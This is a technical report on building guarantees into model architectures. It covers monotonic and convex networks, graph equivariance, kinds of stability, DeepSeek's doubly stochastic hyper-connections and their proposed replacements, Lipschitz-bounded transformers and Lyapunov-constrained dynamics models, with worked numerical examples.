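# Structural inductive biases for stability, auditability and constraint satisfaction in learning systems

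## What is a structural prior, and what can it guarantee that training cannot?

A structural inductive bias, or structural prior, is an assumption that a designer builds into the architecture of a machine-learning model before training. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit a set of examples. The architecture is the formula that uses those numbers, and it determines which functions the model can express. If all of those functions share a property, training cannot remove it. Convolutional networks, which apply one small filter at every position of an image, are the best-known example. Designers use structural priors to keep learning systems stable, hold outputs within required limits and let people inspect how a model works. However, if the architecture enforces a rule that is false for some of the data, the model cannot fit that data.

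### Why a learner needs assumptions

Suppose a learner has seen the inputs 1, 2 and 3 give the outputs 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The line y = x fits this data exactly and predicts 4 for the input 4. The curve y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) also fits it exactly, but predicts 10. Nothing in the data favours either prediction. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) makes the general point that deductive logic alone forces no relation between seen and unseen data, so a learner has to make assumptions.

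The computer scientist Tom Mitchell named these assumptions "bias" in 1980, and *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) traces the problem back to Hume's doubts about induction. The usual term is now "inductive bias", meaning whatever leads a learner to prefer one generalisation over another when both fit the examples. Mitchell's argument does not endorse biases in general, though it is sometimes read that way. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) points out that among the generalisations consistent with the data there is always one that gets every new case wrong.

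A model's hypothesis class is the set of all functions it can express as its parameters vary. For the model y = Ax + B, the class is the set of all straight lines. A structural prior excludes functions from this class. Inductive bias is a broader term, which also covers how the loss function (the score that training tries to reduce) and the algorithm that updates the parameters steer a learner towards some functions within the class.

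Approximation error is the error that remains when an architecture excludes the true function, and more data cannot remove it. Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024), in *The Technology of Outrage*, give the simplest case, a straight-line model of data that follow y = x². Over inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1, the best available line is flat, at y = 1/3, and its mean squared error is 4/45, or about 0.09. Estimation error comes from fitting parameters to a finite, noisy sample. If the true function is a line, and the learner has one measurement at x = 0 and one at x = 1, each typically off by 0.1, the fitted slope will typically be off by 0.14. With a hundred measurements at each end, it will typically be off by 0.014. Restricting the hypothesis class never lowers approximation error and usually lowers estimation error, so a restriction can help or hurt.

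The case for structural priors in this report's sense rests on guarantees as much as on accuracy. A soft preference makes some functions less likely without excluding any, so it cannot guarantee anything. Some researchers nevertheless think the restrictions are mostly unnecessary. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues for very flexible models with a soft preference for simple solutions. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) similarly holds that in large neural networks the hard limits of the hypothesis class matter less than the soft preferences inside it. Both may well be right about how large networks come to predict accurately.

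### Four places to put a requirement

Suppose a program that estimates house prices must never lower its estimate because a house has one more room. Its designer could put that requirement into the training data, the loss, a run-time filter or the architecture.

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, with outputs that obey the rule. It suits symmetries best (a mirrored photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat), but the model learns the rule only approximately, and mostly near the examples. How close to exact the rule becomes at large scale is an empirical question, discussed later. A penalty term increases the training loss whenever the model breaks the rule at a point the designer checks. Both methods impose a soft constraint, which means that training encourages the model to obey the rule but the finished model can still break it.

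A filter leaves the trained model as it is and corrects its answers. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) does this with the house-price example. If the network predicts a higher price for three rooms than for four, an "upper envelope" raises the four-room price to match, while a "lower envelope" lowers the three-room price instead. The program builds the envelope at prediction time, so each prediction involves a search for points that break the rule. The combined system obeys a hard constraint, one that it cannot violate, but anyone who calls the network directly still gets the uncorrected answers.

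Building the rule into the architecture also makes it a hard constraint, with no correction needed afterwards. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) describes an intermediate approach that trains with a penalty, checks the result mathematically, and raises the penalty until the network passes. The certificate covers only the parameters that were checked, so further training voids it.

### An exponential against a penalty

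The smallest useful example of a structural prior has a single trainable parameter θ:

f(x) = exp(θ) x

The slope of f is exp(θ), which is positive for every real θ, so f increases in x whatever happens in training. This is a guarantee by construction, a property that holds for every input and every setting of the trainable parameters, within stated conditions. The training algorithm needs no change, because θ can take any real value. If the data follow a decreasing line such as y = −x, training will push θ towards minus infinity, and the slope will approach zero but stay positive.

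A line through the origin is a poor model of most things, but the device scales. Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, apply it to a network that carries a learnable curve on every connection. Each curve is a spline, a smooth curve joined from polynomial pieces, and it rises if its coefficients rise in order. The network therefore stores the first coefficient freely and gets each later one by adding an exponential:

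c₁ = ω₁, and cₖ = cₖ₋₁ + exp(ωₖ)

The connection weights are exponentials as well, so every layer is an increasing function, and so is their composition. Other requirements can be built in just as simply. *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for Entropy Prediction in Heterogeneous Systems* (2026) keeps the predicted rate of entropy generation positive, as the second law of thermodynamics requires, by passing the output through ln(1 + eᶻ), which is positive for every z.

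Now the alternative. Take a flexible network, and add to its loss a penalty for any falling slope at a list of sample points. Say the points are the multiples of 0.01. The function

g(x) = x + 0.002 sin(200πx)

has a slope of about 2.26 at every one of them, so the penalty is zero. Halfway between neighbouring points its slope is about −0.26. It falls a hundred times in every unit of x, and the check never registers it. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015) already made the general point a decade ago: a penalty on sampled pairs of inputs secures nothing about the rest.

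*Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon, 2026) fitted small networks to 100 noisy observations of a curve, penalised negative slopes at 200 points, and then checked for negative slopes at 10,000. The penalty method passed this check in 2 of 100 runs with different random seeds, while an architecture whose output can only increase passed in all 100. The violations were small, affecting 0.6% of the test points on average, with a worst slope of about −0.0003. Gaps between the penalised points are only part of the cause. The penalty supplies no gradient where the slope is already acceptable, so later training steps that reduce the error on the data can make the slope negative. Wiedemann and colleagues call this constraint drift.

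The same experiment contains the best evidence for soft methods. Wiedemann and colleagues' own method trains a second network, whose outputs cannot be negative, as a target for the first network's slope. It too produced no violations in any of 100 runs. On a harder task with four or five inputs, where the function had to be convex (curved upwards everywhere), it violated the constraint in every run, while an architecture convex by construction satisfied it but fitted the data less closely. The team recommends using an architectural constraint by default wherever one exists, because nothing proves that their own method satisfies the constraint between grid points. That recommendation seems right, even though a soft method can match a hard one in tests.

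The proof matters most when conditions change after training. *From Specification to Architecture* (2026) warns that a softly constrained model may satisfy a rule on data like its training data but violate it on different data. Disturbing the parameters has a similar effect. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) cites a 2020 lake temperature model by Daw and colleagues, whose architecture makes water density increase with depth. That rule still held when dropout randomly switched off units in the network, but rules imposed through the loss did not.

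### Renumbering a graph

Symmetry gives a second kind of guarantee. A model is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output correspondingly, and invariant if the output stays the same. A program that outlines the cat in a photograph should be equivariant to shifts, since the outline should move with the cat, while a program that only reports whether there is a cat should be invariant to them.

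In their tutorials on machine learning for mathematicians, Howard, Qi and Silva (2026), in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, work through a network for directed graphs, which are points (vertices) joined by arrows. The numbering of the vertices is arbitrary, so it should make no difference. Each layer of the network computes a new description of a vertex from its old description, plus one sum over the vertices that point to it and another over those that it points to. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Renumber the vertices, and the same descriptions come out under the new numbers. In symbols, with A for the table of arrows, X for the starting descriptions, P for the renumbering and H for the network:

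H(PAPᵀ, PX) = P H(A, X)

The equation holds for any parameters, including random ones before training. In the tutorial's test on one graph, the deviation was exactly 0.0 for both the vertex descriptions and the invariant output for the whole graph. A model trained with augmentation would have to learn this from examples, and the vertices of a nine-vertex graph can be numbered in 362,880 ways.

An untrained network also scores zero, so the score measures symmetry rather than correctness. The accuracy came from training. After learning from 800 graphs with seven or eight vertices, the network correctly classified 99% of 100 graphs with nine vertices.

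### Four meanings of stability

"Stability" has at least four meanings in this literature, and a model can have one kind without the others. *A Learning Stability Profile for Finite-Dimensional Learning Dynamics* (2025) notes that the formal notions of stability are related but usually apply to different objects.

Training stability concerns how the parameters behave during training. If a model's loss is ½aθ², with a > 0, each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies θ by 1 − ηa. When ηa is larger than 2, the magnitude of θ grows with every step, and training diverges.

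Input stability means that a small change in a trained model's input produces only a small change in its output. The standard measure is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. It is 3 for 3x and 2 for x² on the interval from 0 to 1, but x² has no finite Lipschitz constant on the whole line. A model can be guaranteed to increase with its input without being stable. The exponential model always increases, but its Lipschitz constant is exp(θ), which can be arbitrarily large. A designer can guarantee both properties by defining the slope so that it always stays between 0 and a chosen limit. *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021) builds networks with both properties, and notes that ordinary regularisation, the usual remedy for overfitting, would not in general guarantee either.

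Dynamical stability matters when a model's output becomes its next input, as in a simulation. Repeatedly multiplying by 0.5 brings any starting value towards zero. Multiplying by 1.1 enlarges an error by only 10% in a single step (a Lipschitz constant of 1.1), but by almost 14,000 times after a hundred steps.

A learner has algorithmic stability if training it on two slightly different samples produces models that behave alike. Uniform stability, the strict version, measures the largest change in loss on any single case when one training example changes, over all possible datasets. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows that this number bounds the expected gap between a model's error on its training data and on new data. Averaging n numbers between 0 and 1 is stable in this sense, because replacing one number shifts the average by at most 1/n. A learner that ignores its data is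 even more stable, but it is useless. Designers can also get algorithmic stability without changing the architecture, by averaging several trained models. *Algorithmic stability via ensembling* (Barber and Samworth, 2026) works out how much stability this provides.

### Auditability and constraint satisfaction

Auditability is the degree to which a person can check from the model itself what its output depends on and whether it obeys a stated rule. For exp(θ)x, the audit takes one line of algebra and doesn't require knowing θ. In the larger network of Krasnov and colleagues, the sign of each constrained input's effect is also fixed in advance, and an auditor can plot the curve on any connection, but must read the size of the effect from the trained parameters. With an ordinary network, an auditor can only test inputs or run a verification program, which may be slow.

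Constraint satisfaction means that the output lies in the permitted set for every input in a stated domain. Tests show how many sampled points break the rule and by how much, but the worst violation may lie between those points. Howard and colleagues, for example, trained a small network to solve a differential equation by penalising its residual, the amount by which it fails to satisfy the equation, at 50 points. The final loss corresponds to a typical residual of about 0.019. They then bounded the residual over the whole interval using interval arithmetic, which carries guaranteed upper and lower limits through every step of a calculation. The bound was 0.077, about four times the typical residual.

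### What no guarantee by construction covers

A structural prior can guarantee that a model obeys a rule, but the rule may be wrong. Wiedemann and colleagues deliberately chose a test curve that does not always increase. It rises from about 0 to about 6.9 overall but falls by about 0.27 across its middle third. The increasing architecture passed all 100 runs, but it cannot represent a decrease, so it was wrong about that stretch in every run.

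Proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In standard double precision, exp(−750) rounds to 0, so the increasing function is flat at θ = −750. The graph network's zero symmetry error is also partly luck, because rounded sums can differ in the last digit when the order of their terms changes. Larger violations come from parts of a system that the proof leaves out. Convolutional networks are nominally equivariant to shifts, but Wilson notes that aliasing, the distortion that appears when a network samples an image too coarsely, breaks the symmetry in practice. He cites a 2023 finding that trained vision transformers, which have no such constraint, can be more equivariant than convolutional networks.

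A guarantee about a model may also fail to carry over to the world. The bound of 0.077 limits how far the network can be from satisfying its equation. Bounding its distance from the true solution takes further mathematics, and neither bound shows that the equation describes the physical system. Similarly, the house-price program cannot predict a lower price when a room is added, but an owner who splits a good living room into two cramped bedrooms may still get less for the house.

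## How can an architecture keep the training of a deep network stable?

Each layer of a deep network transforms the output of the layer before it, so small magnifications and reductions compound with depth, just as they do when a model runs repeatedly on its own outputs. The same compounding happens in reverse during training. To find the gradient, which is how much the loss changes with each parameter, the training algorithm works back from the output and multiplies together the effects of all the later layers. A gradient that grows too large makes the next training step far too long, and one that almost vanishes leaves the early layers untrained.

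Layers usually multiply their input, a list of numbers called a vector, by a matrix of trainable weights. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, so it is the matrix's Lipschitz constant. The norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their norms, so if every norm is at most 1, the signal cannot explode at any depth, though it can still vanish.

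### The identity path

A residual connection, which He and colleagues introduced for image recognition in 2016, adds a layer's output to its input instead of replacing the input:

x₍ₗ₊₁₎ = xₗ + F(xₗ)

With residual connections, the signal after many layers is the original x plus the sum of everything the layers have added. The x term passes through unmultiplied, and so does the matching term in the gradient, so the gradient no longer depends entirely on a long product. *mHC* (Xie, Wei et al., 2025) attributes much of the residual connection's success in large language models to this identity path.

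The identity path does not stop a signal from growing. If F copied its input, the signal would double at every layer and exceed 10¹⁸ after 60 layers. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, therefore also rescale the input to F at each layer. This keeps each layer's contribution moderate, so the signal grows by addition rather than multiplication.

### Several streams and a matrix between them

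In 2024 Zhu and colleagues proposed hyper-connections, which replace the single running signal with several parallel streams, usually four. Each layer reads a weighted blend of the streams and writes its output back to them with a second set of weights. Between layers, a small matrix H mixes the streams with one another:

X₍ₗ₊₁₎ = Hₗ Xₗ + (the layer's output, written back to the streams)

The network computes part of H from its current input, so every token (a word or a piece of one) gets its own mixing matrix. The streams let the network carry more information between layers without enlarging the layers, which do most of the arithmetic. However, a signal passing from an early layer to a late one is multiplied by every H in between, whereas with a single residual stream it is multiplied by 1.

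Suppose two streams hold the values 3 and 1, and H has the rows (1.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1.1). Ignoring what the layers add, one step turns the streams into 3.4 and 1.4. Their average, the shared signal, grows from 2 to 2.4, while their difference stays at 2. Over 60 such steps, the shared signal grows by a factor of 1.2⁶⁰, or about 56,000. No entry of H looks alarming, and ordinary training does not prevent the rows from summing to 1.2.

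Xie and colleagues at DeepSeek found this kind of growth in a language model with 27 billion parameters. The model has 30 blocks with two layers each, so the streams mix 60 times. They measured the largest row and column sums of the product of the mixing matrices, which show how much the product can magnify the signal going forward and the gradient coming back. The peak was about 3,000, which a gain of 14% per mixing step is enough to produce. The training loss jumped unexpectedly around training step 12,000, and the gradient became erratic at the same time.

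### DeepSeek's constraint

Xie and colleagues' remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires each mixing matrix to be doubly stochastic, meaning that it has no negative entries and each row and column sums to 1. Each new stream is therefore a weighted average of the old ones. Each old stream also contributes a total weight of 1 to the new streams, so mixing leaves the average across streams unchanged. With a single stream, the only doubly stochastic matrix is the number 1, which gives the ordinary residual connection.

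The spectral norm of a doubly stochastic matrix is at most 1. By Birkhoff's theorem, any such matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices, which only reorder the streams. Reordering leaves a vector's length unchanged, and an average of vectors of equal length cannot be longer than they are. The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic. If A and B are doubly stochastic and **1** is a column of ones, then AB**1** = A**1** = **1**, so the rows of AB sum to 1. The same argument works for the columns, and the entries of AB are non-negative because they are sums of products of non-negative numbers. The product of these matrices across any number of layers therefore also has a spectral norm of at most 1.

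To produce such matrices from freely trainable numbers, mHC first takes the exponential of every entry, which makes them all positive. It then applies the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, which divides each column by its sum, then each row by its sum, and repeats. Suppose the exponentials give the rows (4, 1) and (1, 1). Dividing the columns gives (0.8, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.5), and dividing the rows then gives (0.62, 0.38) and (0.29, 0.71). The columns now sum to 0.90 and 1.10. After a second round they sum to 0.99 and 1.01, and the matrix approaches (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3) as the rounds continue.

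The limit is doubly stochastic for any starting numbers, but mHC stops after 20 rounds. Each round ends with the row division, so the rows sum to exactly 1 and the columns only approximately. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the peak gain of the whole product was about 1.6 instead of 1. Liu, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, found larger errors in a smaller model, with column sums of up to 2.0 in single layers and 3.6 for the product over 28 layers. Wang and Qiu (2026), in *Accelerating Birkhoff Projection for Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, warn that the norm is "uncontrolled" after too few rounds.

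That claim is too strong, because stopping early weakens the guarantee without removing it. When non-negative matrices have rows that sum to 1, their product is also non-negative with rows that sum to 1, so none of its entries can exceed 1. With four streams, no column of the product can then sum to more than 4, and its spectral norm cannot exceed 2 (the square root of 1 × 4), whatever the depth. Wang and Qiu contribute a faster and more accurate solver. They reduce the four-stream problem to three unknowns and apply Newton's method, and they report speed-ups of more than 20 times on large batches.

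### What the constraint gained and cost

Xie and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models with 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Such models use only some of their parameters for each token (about 4 billion in the largest). The 27-billion-parameter mHC model, trained on 262 billion tokens, finished with a loss 0.021 lower than that of the same model with ordinary residual connections. The advantage shrank only slightly from the smallest size to the largest. The table gives some of the largest models' test scores.

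| Test | Ordinary residual | Hyper-connections | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP (reading) | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| Mean of all eight tests | 53.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 |

Although unstable, the unconstrained model finished training and beat the ordinary one on all eight tests. mHC gained 4.5 points on average, of which hyper-connections alone accounted for 3.6 and the constraint for only 0.9. The argument for the constraint therefore depends mostly on larger models, where a jump in the loss could ruin an expensive run. Xie and colleagues mention in-house experiments on larger models but give no figures.

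mHC adds little arithmetic, but moving four streams in and out of memory is slow. Xie and colleagues calculate that a straightforward version of hyper-connections reads about ten times as much data per layer as a residual connection and writes about thirteen times as much. They wrote custom GPU code that merges several operations into one, recomputed some intermediate values instead of storing them, and overlapped communication with computation. With these optimizations, mHC added 6.7% to training time. A team without them should expect a larger increase.

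DeepSeek has since used mHC in DeepSeek-V4, whose Pro version appeared on Hugging Face on 23 April 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), lists mHC first among the changes from the previous generation. This adoption shows that the method is practical at that scale, but not how much of V4's stability comes from mHC, because DeepSeek also changed the attention mechanism and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates).

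### Does the constraint stop the streams from mixing?

Applying the doubly stochastic matrix H with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) to the earlier two streams, which hold 3 and 1, gives 2.8 and 1.2. Each step keeps the average at 2 but multiplies the difference by 0.8, so the difference falls from 2 to 1.6 after one step. After 60 steps it is 0.8⁶⁰ of its original size, or about 1.5 millionths, and the two streams are almost identical. For half of the difference to survive 60 steps, the streams could exchange no more than about 0.6% of their contents at each step. In a real network, the layers keep writing new differences into the streams, so the loss is less total, but the differences written by any one layer fade in the same way.

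Liu and colleagues argue that this is why trained mHC networks hardly mix their streams. In their view, the constraint lets a layer mix streams only by blurring them together, so trained layers mix very little. In a model with 0.75 billion parameters, they measured the largest entry in each row of the learned matrices. The median for every layer was between 0.90 and 1, so each stream passed through mostly unchanged.

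*cmHC* (2026) offers a different explanation for the same behaviour. Designers usually initialise the mixing matrices close to the identity matrix, which leaves every stream unchanged. When *cmHC* initialised them close to another permutation, they stayed close to that one instead. The paper concludes that the permutation favoured at the start receives the largest updates and suppresses the rest. The starting point therefore determines which unmixed arrangement the network keeps. This does not refute Liu and colleagues, since every permutation preserves the differences between streams as well as the identity does.

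*cmHC* tests the effect of removing the mixing in small language models of three sizes, on two datasets. In all six cases, four streams with no mixing matrix came within 0.004 of mHC's validation loss (the loss on held-out text), and were sometimes better. A single ordinary stream had a loss 0.045 to 0.09 higher than four unmixed ones. In these models, nearly all of mHC's benefit over a single stream came from having separate streams.

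This seems to contradict Xie and colleagues, who attribute 0.022 of the 0.027 improvement in loss from unconstrained hyper-connections to the mixing matrix. But they added the mixing matrix before the learned reading and writing weights and never tested those weights without mixing, so their experiment doesn't show what four separate streams would have achieved. If unmixed streams did as well in large models, a designer could drop the matrix and the Sinkhorn rounds, and keep the identity path exactly. This is a conjecture, because the comparisons with unmixed streams in *cmHC* stop at about 0.36 billion parameters.

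### Proposed replacements

Liu and colleagues keep the row and column sums at 1 and the spectral norm at 1, but allow negative entries. With two streams this changes nothing, because the two conditions already rule out negative entries. With three streams it allows a matrix such as

(2/3, −1/3, 2/3)
(2/3, 2/3, −1/3)
(−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

It blends every stream with the others and preserves the length of every vector, so no difference is lost. A doubly stochastic matrix can preserve all lengths only by reordering the streams. The new set of matrices is also closed under multiplication, so the stability argument still holds. The construction is exact and needs no Sinkhorn rounds.

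Liu and colleagues trained three models with between 0.75 and 1.5 billion parameters. Averaged over eight tests, their method scored 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points above mHC, which scored 0 to 0.5 above ordinary residual connections. The direction is consistent, but the evidence is weak. On MMLU, one of the eight tests, every model scored between 24% and 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They also report that their learned mixing beat unmixed streams in all three models. This comparison matters most if mHC's mixing contributes so little.

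*cmHC* takes the opposite approach and keeps the matrices doubly stochastic, but pulls each one slightly towards the matrix that averages all streams equally, so that no stream is left entirely unmixed. Too much mixing would make the streams hard to distinguish. With the paper's preferred setting, each such layer removes at least 4% of a measure of how distinguishable the streams are, and 48 layers in a row would leave at most 14% of it. *cmHC* therefore applies the pull only to the first few layers. With the pull in two layers, the 48-layer model's validation loss on one dataset was 3.1904, against 3.1909 for unmixed streams, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. A much stronger pull in every layer raised the loss to 3.2169. In a model with 6 billion parameters, the method finished 0.002 ahead of mHC. For a model with 300 billion, *cmHC* reports a lead of 0.016, but only at step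 2,000, early in training.

Other variants aim for exactly doubly stochastic matrices. mHC-lite learns a weighted average of all the permutation matrices. This is practical for four streams, which have 24 permutations, but Liu and colleagues ran out of GPU memory with seven streams, which have 5,040. *TBP-mHC* (Lyubinin, 2026) fills in the matrix one entry at a time and keeps each entry within the range that still allows the rows and columns to sum to 1. For four streams, this takes nine free parameters and can produce every doubly stochastic matrix with no zero entries.

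Exact methods have not yet improved accuracy over the original mHC. In Lyubinin's only experiment with repeated runs, the average validation loss was 3.483 for the original mHC and between 3.486 and 3.487 for the three exact methods. The mathematical objection to mHC is sound, because doubly stochastic matrices cannot mix streams without blurring them, but nobody has yet shown that removing this limit helps much. For a designer who wants stable training, the original constraint or no mixing at all looks like the safer choice.

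### Bounding the whole transformer

mHC limits only what happens between layers. The layers themselves can still magnify their inputs, so the constraint gives no Lipschitz bound for the network as a whole. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried to enforce one throughout training.

In a plain chain of layers, the bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. A residual connection complicates this. If a block F has the constant K, then x + F(x) can have a constant as large as 1 + K, so even with K = 1 the bound doubles at every layer. Newhouse and colleagues therefore use a weighted average. In a network of N layers, each layer outputs

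((N − 1)/N) x + (1/N) F(x)

which multiplies the bound by (N − 1 + K)/N. If K is 1, this factor is 1, and depth costs nothing. If K is larger, the bound compounds. Consider a block made of two weight matrices that each have a norm of 16, with a function between them whose slope never exceeds 1. Its K can be as high as 256, and twelve such layers give a bound of about 10¹⁶.

A transformer combines information from different tokens through attention, which in its standard form has no finite Lipschitz constant. Attention multiplies together quantities computed from the input, so, like x², it becomes steeper as the input grows. Newhouse and colleagues scale these products down more than usual. They also calculate a limit on the signal's size at each layer and use it to bound attention's sensitivity there. They remove the usual normalisation layers so that every operation has bounded sensitivity.

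The remaining step is to limit the weight matrices. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches vectors in different directions, and the largest is its spectral norm. After each training step, the team corrected the weights with one of seven methods. Ordinary weight decay shrinks all the singular values by the same proportion. Spectral normalisation divides the matrix by its spectral norm. The team's own "spectral soft cap" lowers large singular values and barely changes small ones, while its "spectral hammer" resets only the largest. The hammer cannot guarantee a bound on the spectral norm, because several singular values may grow in the same step.

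Unlike mHC's formula, these corrections do not give a guarantee by construction, so further training without them could break the bound.

The choice of optimiser also matters. AdamW, the common choice, does not control the spectral norm of its updates. Muon, which DeepSeek also used for V4, produces updates whose norm is at most the learning rate η. Suppose that weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ sets its strength, and that the norm of a matrix is at most 1/λ before the step. Afterwards it is at most

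(1 − ηλ)(1/λ) + η = 1/λ

So with Muon, ordinary weight decay puts a hard limit on the norm. Across 2,400 training runs on images and Shakespeare's text, Muon consistently reached lower loss and lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW. In one pair of small image classifiers with equal accuracy (about 45%), the bound was 15.2 with Muon and the soft cap, compared with 7,618.8 with AdamW and weight decay. The Muon network also kept its accuracy under larger deliberate distortions of the images.

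A transformer with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 reached a validation loss of 1.29 on Shakespeare's text. A larger published baseline, trained for longer with AdamW, reached 1.47, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that it may not have been carefully tuned. The result still shows that a small transformer can learn a simple task under a tight bound.

The tight bound did not survive the move to 145 million parameters and text from the internet.

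| Limit on the norm of each weight matrix | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy on the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, standard architecture | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 (soft cap) | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| None, modified architecture | None | 0.7 billion | Training diverged |

With a bound of 10, the model's loss was 5.05, compared with the baseline's 3.28, so it typically gave the correct next token about a sixth of the probability that the baseline did. Matching the baseline required letting the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴ and training on four times as many tokens.

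A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless as a certificate of input stability. It guarantees that the output changes by less than 1 only if the input changes by less than 10⁻²⁶⁴. In standard double precision, the smallest possible change to a number near 1 is about 10⁻¹⁶, so the guarantee covers no change that a computer could make to such a number. Even a bound of 10 is of little use for edits to text. The smallest edit replaces one token with another. Since the model represents each token as a vector with a typical entry of at most 1, the replacement can shift the input by as much as 2, and the output could then move by 20. Small bounds are more useful for images or sensor readings, which can change by tiny amounts.

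The network's true Lipschitz constant is probably far below 10²⁶⁴, because the calculation assumes the worst case at every layer and those worst cases need not occur together. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest value inside the constrained model was 160, against 148,480 in the baseline. But small values on one batch don't guarantee small values on other inputs, and computing the exact constant of a large network is intractable.

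The weight limits kept the modified architecture's training stable, even though it had none of the normalisation layers that transformers usually depend on. Without the limits, training diverged. The size of the overall bound hardly matters for training stability, as long as no weight matrix can grow without limit. Newhouse and colleagues leave open whether training would stay stable in larger models.

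## How can a learned model of a changing system be made stable?

A model of a physical system that runs on its own outputs has no last layer, so its chain of multiplications can be much longer than a deep network's. Engineers often train such a model to predict the velocity of the system's state, meaning how fast each quantity in it is changing, and then simulate the system by adding up many small steps, a process called a rollout. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (Manchester, Revay and Wang, 2021) points out that models with feedback are often unstable even when the system that produced the data is stable.

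### Equilibrium and Lyapunov functions

The state x of a pendulum consists of its angle θ from the vertical and its angular velocity ω. A pendulum that hangs straight down at rest (θ = 0, ω = 0) stays there, so this state is an equilibrium. With friction, a swinging pendulum returns to it. The equilibrium is exponentially stable if the distance to it shrinks at least as fast as a decaying exponential:

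‖x(t)‖ ≤ m ‖x(0)‖ e^(−kt)

for some positive constants m and k. The constant m leaves room for a temporary increase in distance. Stability is global if the inequality holds from every starting state.

A Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, can prove stability without anyone having to solve for the motion. It is a quantity V that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and falls along every trajectory. The pendulum's energy almost qualifies. Friction drains it whenever the pendulum moves, but at the end of each swing ω is zero and the energy briefly stops falling. Adding a cross term solves this. For small swings, with convenient units and friction, θ changes at the rate ω, and ω changes at the rate −θ − ω. The function

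V = ½(θ² + θω + ω²)

then changes at a rate of exactly −V at every moment.

If V always decreases at a rate of at least αV, it is at most V(0)e^(−αt) after time t. If V also stays between two fixed multiples of the squared distance, the distance shrinks exponentially at rate α/2.

Finding a Lyapunov function V for a given system is usually hard. *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models* (Manek and Kolter, 2020) avoids the search by learning V together with the model and constraining the model so that V decreases along its trajectories.

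### Correcting the velocity

Their model contains two networks. The first has no restrictions and computes a trial velocity f̂(x). The second computes V(x). The gradient ∇V points in the direction in which V rises fastest, so at the trial velocity V would change at the rate ∇V·f̂. If this is above −αV, the model subtracts just enough velocity along the gradient to bring it down to −αV:

f(x) = f̂(x) − ∇V(x) · max(0, ∇V(x)·f̂(x) + αV(x)) / ‖∇V(x)‖²

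In one dimension, with V = x²/2 and α = 1, V and its gradient are both 2 at x = 2. A trial velocity of 1 would make V rise at a rate of 2, when it should fall at a rate of at least 2, so the excess is 4. The formula subtracts 2 × 4/4 = 2 from the trial velocity, which leaves −1. V now changes at a rate of 2 × (−1) = −2, exactly −αV. A trial velocity of −3 would already make V fall at a rate of 6, so the model would use it unchanged.

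With V = ½‖x‖², the model would change a trial velocity of (1, 5) at the point (2, 0) to (−1, 5). It corrects only the part of the velocity that points away from the equilibrium, so the state can still circle as it approaches, as a pendulum's does. This correction is a special case of a projection layer, which the next section covers.

The correction applies whatever the parameters are, so even an untrained model with random weights is stable. At the equilibrium, the formula gives 0/0, so the designer sets the velocity to zero there. V must have no flat points anywhere else, because a zero gradient would give the correction no direction in which to push the state.

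Manek and Kolter ensure this with an input-convex network, whose output g(x) curves upwards, or at least never downwards, as its input varies. Each layer computes

zᵢ₊₁ = σ(Uᵢzᵢ + Wᵢx + bᵢ)

where U has no negative entries and σ is a convex function that never decreases. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function, and applying σ keeps it convex. The entries of W can have either sign, because a linear term adds no curvature. Training can adjust U freely if the network passes each entry through a function that is always positive, the same device that makes a network increasing.

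The lowest point of g may still be in the wrong place. The model therefore uses

V(x) = σ(g(x) − g(0)) + ε‖x‖²

with a small positive ε and a σ that is zero for all negative inputs. If g is (x − 1)², for example, it lies below g(0) between x = 0 and x = 2. The first term is zero there, and only the small bowl εx² remains, with its lowest point at the equilibrium.

Requiring V to be convex excludes some stable systems, so Manek and Kolter optionally pass x through an invertible network before it enters g. Their theorem covers this version too, but the proof looks incomplete. The invertible network changes the first term of V but not the quadratic term, so the gradients of the two terms could cancel at a point away from the equilibrium, making the gradient of V zero there. Bae, Roh and Choi (2025), in *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems*, treat a non-zero gradient as a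 condition the designer still has to verify.

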